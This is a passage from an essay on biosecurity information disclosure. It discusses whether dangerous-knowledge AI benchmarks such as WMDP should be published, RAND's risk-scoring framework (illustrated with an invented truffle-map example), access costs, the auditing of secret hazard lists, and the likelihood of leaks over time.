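Tests of dangerous knowledge in AI models are also collections, because someone has to gather questions about what would help an attacker. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, released in 2024, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its developers wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, removed those they considered too sensitive and published the rest.

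The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Its developers withhold the questions. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44% on the test. Companies such as Anthropic have since reported scores for their own models.

Both decisions make sense given what the tests contain. Someone studying the public WMDP questions would mostly learn facts related to the dangerous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself, which is why the developers could release them. The virology questions cover know-how that even experts struggle to look up, so a published answer key might supply some of the practical knowledge that novices lacked in the Boston laboratory trial.

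Publication has made WMDP much more useful to outsiders. Any researcher can run it, find a faulty question or use it to test a new safeguard, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they filtered training data. But a public test can measure dangerous knowledge only indirectly, through neighboring questions. A model might do well on those questions and still lack the dangerous knowledge, or do badly on them and still have it.

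Withholding a test also keeps its answers out of training data, which is a reason to withhold even tests on harmless subjects. Suppose a model could answer 40% of a test's questions without having seen the answers, but has memorized the answers to a random half of the test. It would score 100% on that half and 40% on the other, or 70% overall, and nobody could tell from the total how much it had memorized.

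Readers who cannot see the test questions have to trust the developers' claim that a model has beaten the experts, and governments may act on that claim. Outside virologists could partly check the test by examining a random sample of questions. If they examined 30 of the 322 and found nothing wrong, a common rule of thumb would put the share of faulty questions at no more than about 10%. The developers could publish that result without releasing any questions.

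### A truffle map in RAND's decision procedure

*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, which Atanda and colleagues wrote for a RAND research center, helps a team decide which treatment its own work needs. In an invented example, a fungus club wants to publish a digest of 120 public field notes about where wild truffles grow in its county. Anyone can read the notes, but the digest would include a map of the best woods, and commercial pickers might use it to strip those woods of truffles.

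The club fills in the first form, which should take under 30 minutes, while planning the project. It answers yes to the first question because a digest of public notes could amplify an existing information hazard. If it had answered no, it could have skipped the next few questions.

It then describes the worrying information (the map), the likely harm (overpicking and trampled ground), who might cause it and how bad it would be. It proposes ways to reduce the risk and lists the benefits, such as helping wardens decide which woods to protect. The club's leaders read the answers and approve the project.

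The second form is due within eight weeks of the start and no later than the project's midpoint. It has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Four answers receive scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and four for consequence. Suppose the club gives likelihood scores of 4, 3, 3 and 2, which average 3, and consequence scores of 3, 2, 2 and 1, which average 2. The framework converts the averages into final scores, which stay at 3 and 2 in this example. A five-by-five grid then puts the digest in the intermediate group.

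| Risk group | Recommended action |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
| Intermediate | Proceed, but publish without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data |
| High | Proceed, but share results only with selected people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

The club would therefore publish its findings about soil, trees and declining harvests but leave out the map and the list of sites, which wardens could request separately. When the project ends, the club completes both forms again before publishing, in case the work has revealed something unexpected. For example, it might notice that one wood is described so precisely that a reader could find it without the map.

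The procedure is quick, and its first question identifies collections that a reviewer looking only for new facts would miss. But the averages can hide a serious answer, since consequence scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 also average 2. Atanda and colleagues tell leaders to read the written answers as well and not to treat the grid's result as final. They tried the framework on scenarios and on RAND projects but don't report how often different assessors reached the same result. Agreement could be poor, given that the virus specialists disagreed about seven of 22 studies.

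RAND's leaders also judge their own center's work. They can consult a review board that includes outside experts, but they choose when to convene it, and all decisions remain internal. The researchers who proposed the data levels think self-regulation from start to finish is probably inappropriate for dangerous pathogen data, and they want a neutral body that neither funds nor opposes scientists. For a small team's report based on desk research, though, internal review is much better than none, and no outside body exists to review such reports.

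The framework also assesses one project at a time, which Rappert saw as a weakness of journal review. The National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) reports that several participants at a 2025 workshop suggested that publication policies consider what new work makes possible when added to existing knowledge. The fungus club could pass that test this year but fail it next year if another club published a map of paths and gates in the meantime.

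Atanda and colleagues suggest that institutions keep internal logs of their projects, decisions and reasons. The logs would help reviewers notice such combinations, but they would also need protection.

### Costs for small institutions

Controlled access tends to favor large, wealthy institutions because much of the work it requires is the same whatever the institution's size. If an application and its security requirements take 100 hours, that is 20 hours per person at a laboratory of five people and half an hour per person at an institute of 200, which may also have a department to do the work.

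There is some evidence that gatekeepers can be slow and unfair. The US National Institutes of Health has committees that decide who can see certain human genetic data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that the committees can take months to decide, that scientists have complained of arbitrary or obscure decisions, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. These committees protect patients' privacy, but a committee that guards dangerous data would have at least as much reason to be cautious.

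The proposed data levels could add to this burden. Secure computing for AI is expensive, so the researchers want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees helping to cover its running costs. One of the security methods they list for the upper levels recognizes users by how they type and move a cursor. It needs months of data on each person, which would be hard to collect from a visiting student.

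Small laboratories could also benefit. If access to the most dangerous data stayed restricted, developers might feel safer releasing biological AI models openly, and free models help poor institutions most. SecureDNA's software is free, and the IBBIS endowment means the program doesn't depend on a new grant every few years. But a scientist at a little-known institute still has to persuade a committee that the institute is real and the work worthwhile.

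Gatekeepers could publish approval rates and waiting times by country and type of institution to show whether they treat applicants fairly. These figures would reveal nothing dangerous as long as each group was large enough to hide individual applicants. Alexanian has asked people who fail to get access to say why. This helps, but it misses people who never apply.

### Checking a list that outsiders cannot read

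Secrecy can hide mistakes, as it did for a while with the toxin whose sequence researchers withheld in 2013. A hazard database could similarly include harmless items, which would delay legitimate orders, or omit dangerous ones.

Auditors can look for both kinds of error without publishing the list. To find items that don't belong, they could check a random sample. If they found no mistakes in 300 entries, the true error rate would probably be below about 1%. This check wouldn't reveal omissions, so independent experts could draw up their own list of, say, 50 items that ought to be in the database, and the operator could report how many were there. If 45 were, recall would be about 90% for items of that kind.

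A system that answers queries makes the second check easier, because the experts don't need to see the database or hand over their own list. Their result would still depend on how well they chose the 50 items, and specialists who trained with the database's curators might overlook the same things.

Some trusted research environments keep their data private but publish a log of every job that users run on the real data. Outsiders can then see what kind of work the gatekeeper allows. For dangerous data, the log entries would have to be vague enough not to guide readers to the most interesting parts.

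### Access that nobody can take back

Once people have a copy, the gatekeeper can't make them forget it or be sure they have deleted it. A confidentiality agreement gives them a reason to be careful and may allow a penalty if they leak the information. One expert whom Atanda and colleagues consulted warned that it is very hard to control information after giving it to a government, even when officials promise to share it only with those who need it.

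The risk also grows as a program ages. Suppose a gatekeeper gives copies to ten new people each year, and each recipient has a constant 0.1% chance per year of leaking theirs. After five years, recipients have held copies for a total of 150 person-years, and the chance of at least one leak is about 14%. After 20 years, the total is 2,100 person-years and the chance is about 88%. Material in a program that runs forever will therefore probably leak eventually, unless the program has very few users or declassifies the material first.

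Trusted research environments reduce this problem because users never take the data away. The operator can close an account and be fairly confident that the person no longer has the full collection, although they keep whatever they learned. The data-level researchers also suggest hidden marks that would identify the source of a leaked copy, but acknowledge that such marks are hard to keep intact when people edit the data.

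Participants in the National Academies workshop accepted that no control is perfect and favored using several in a row. One speaker compared the effect on a malicious user to "death by a thousand paper cuts". Legitimate users face the same checks, so each extra check should stop enough misuse to justify the work it causes them.

A leak can also become less serious over time. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at the DNA company Twist Bioscience, pointed out in 2025 that the AI tools in the *Science* study were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the study every six months. If that happened and companies kept updating their software, the 2025 data would become a less accurate guide to what current screening can catch, and IBBIS could release them.
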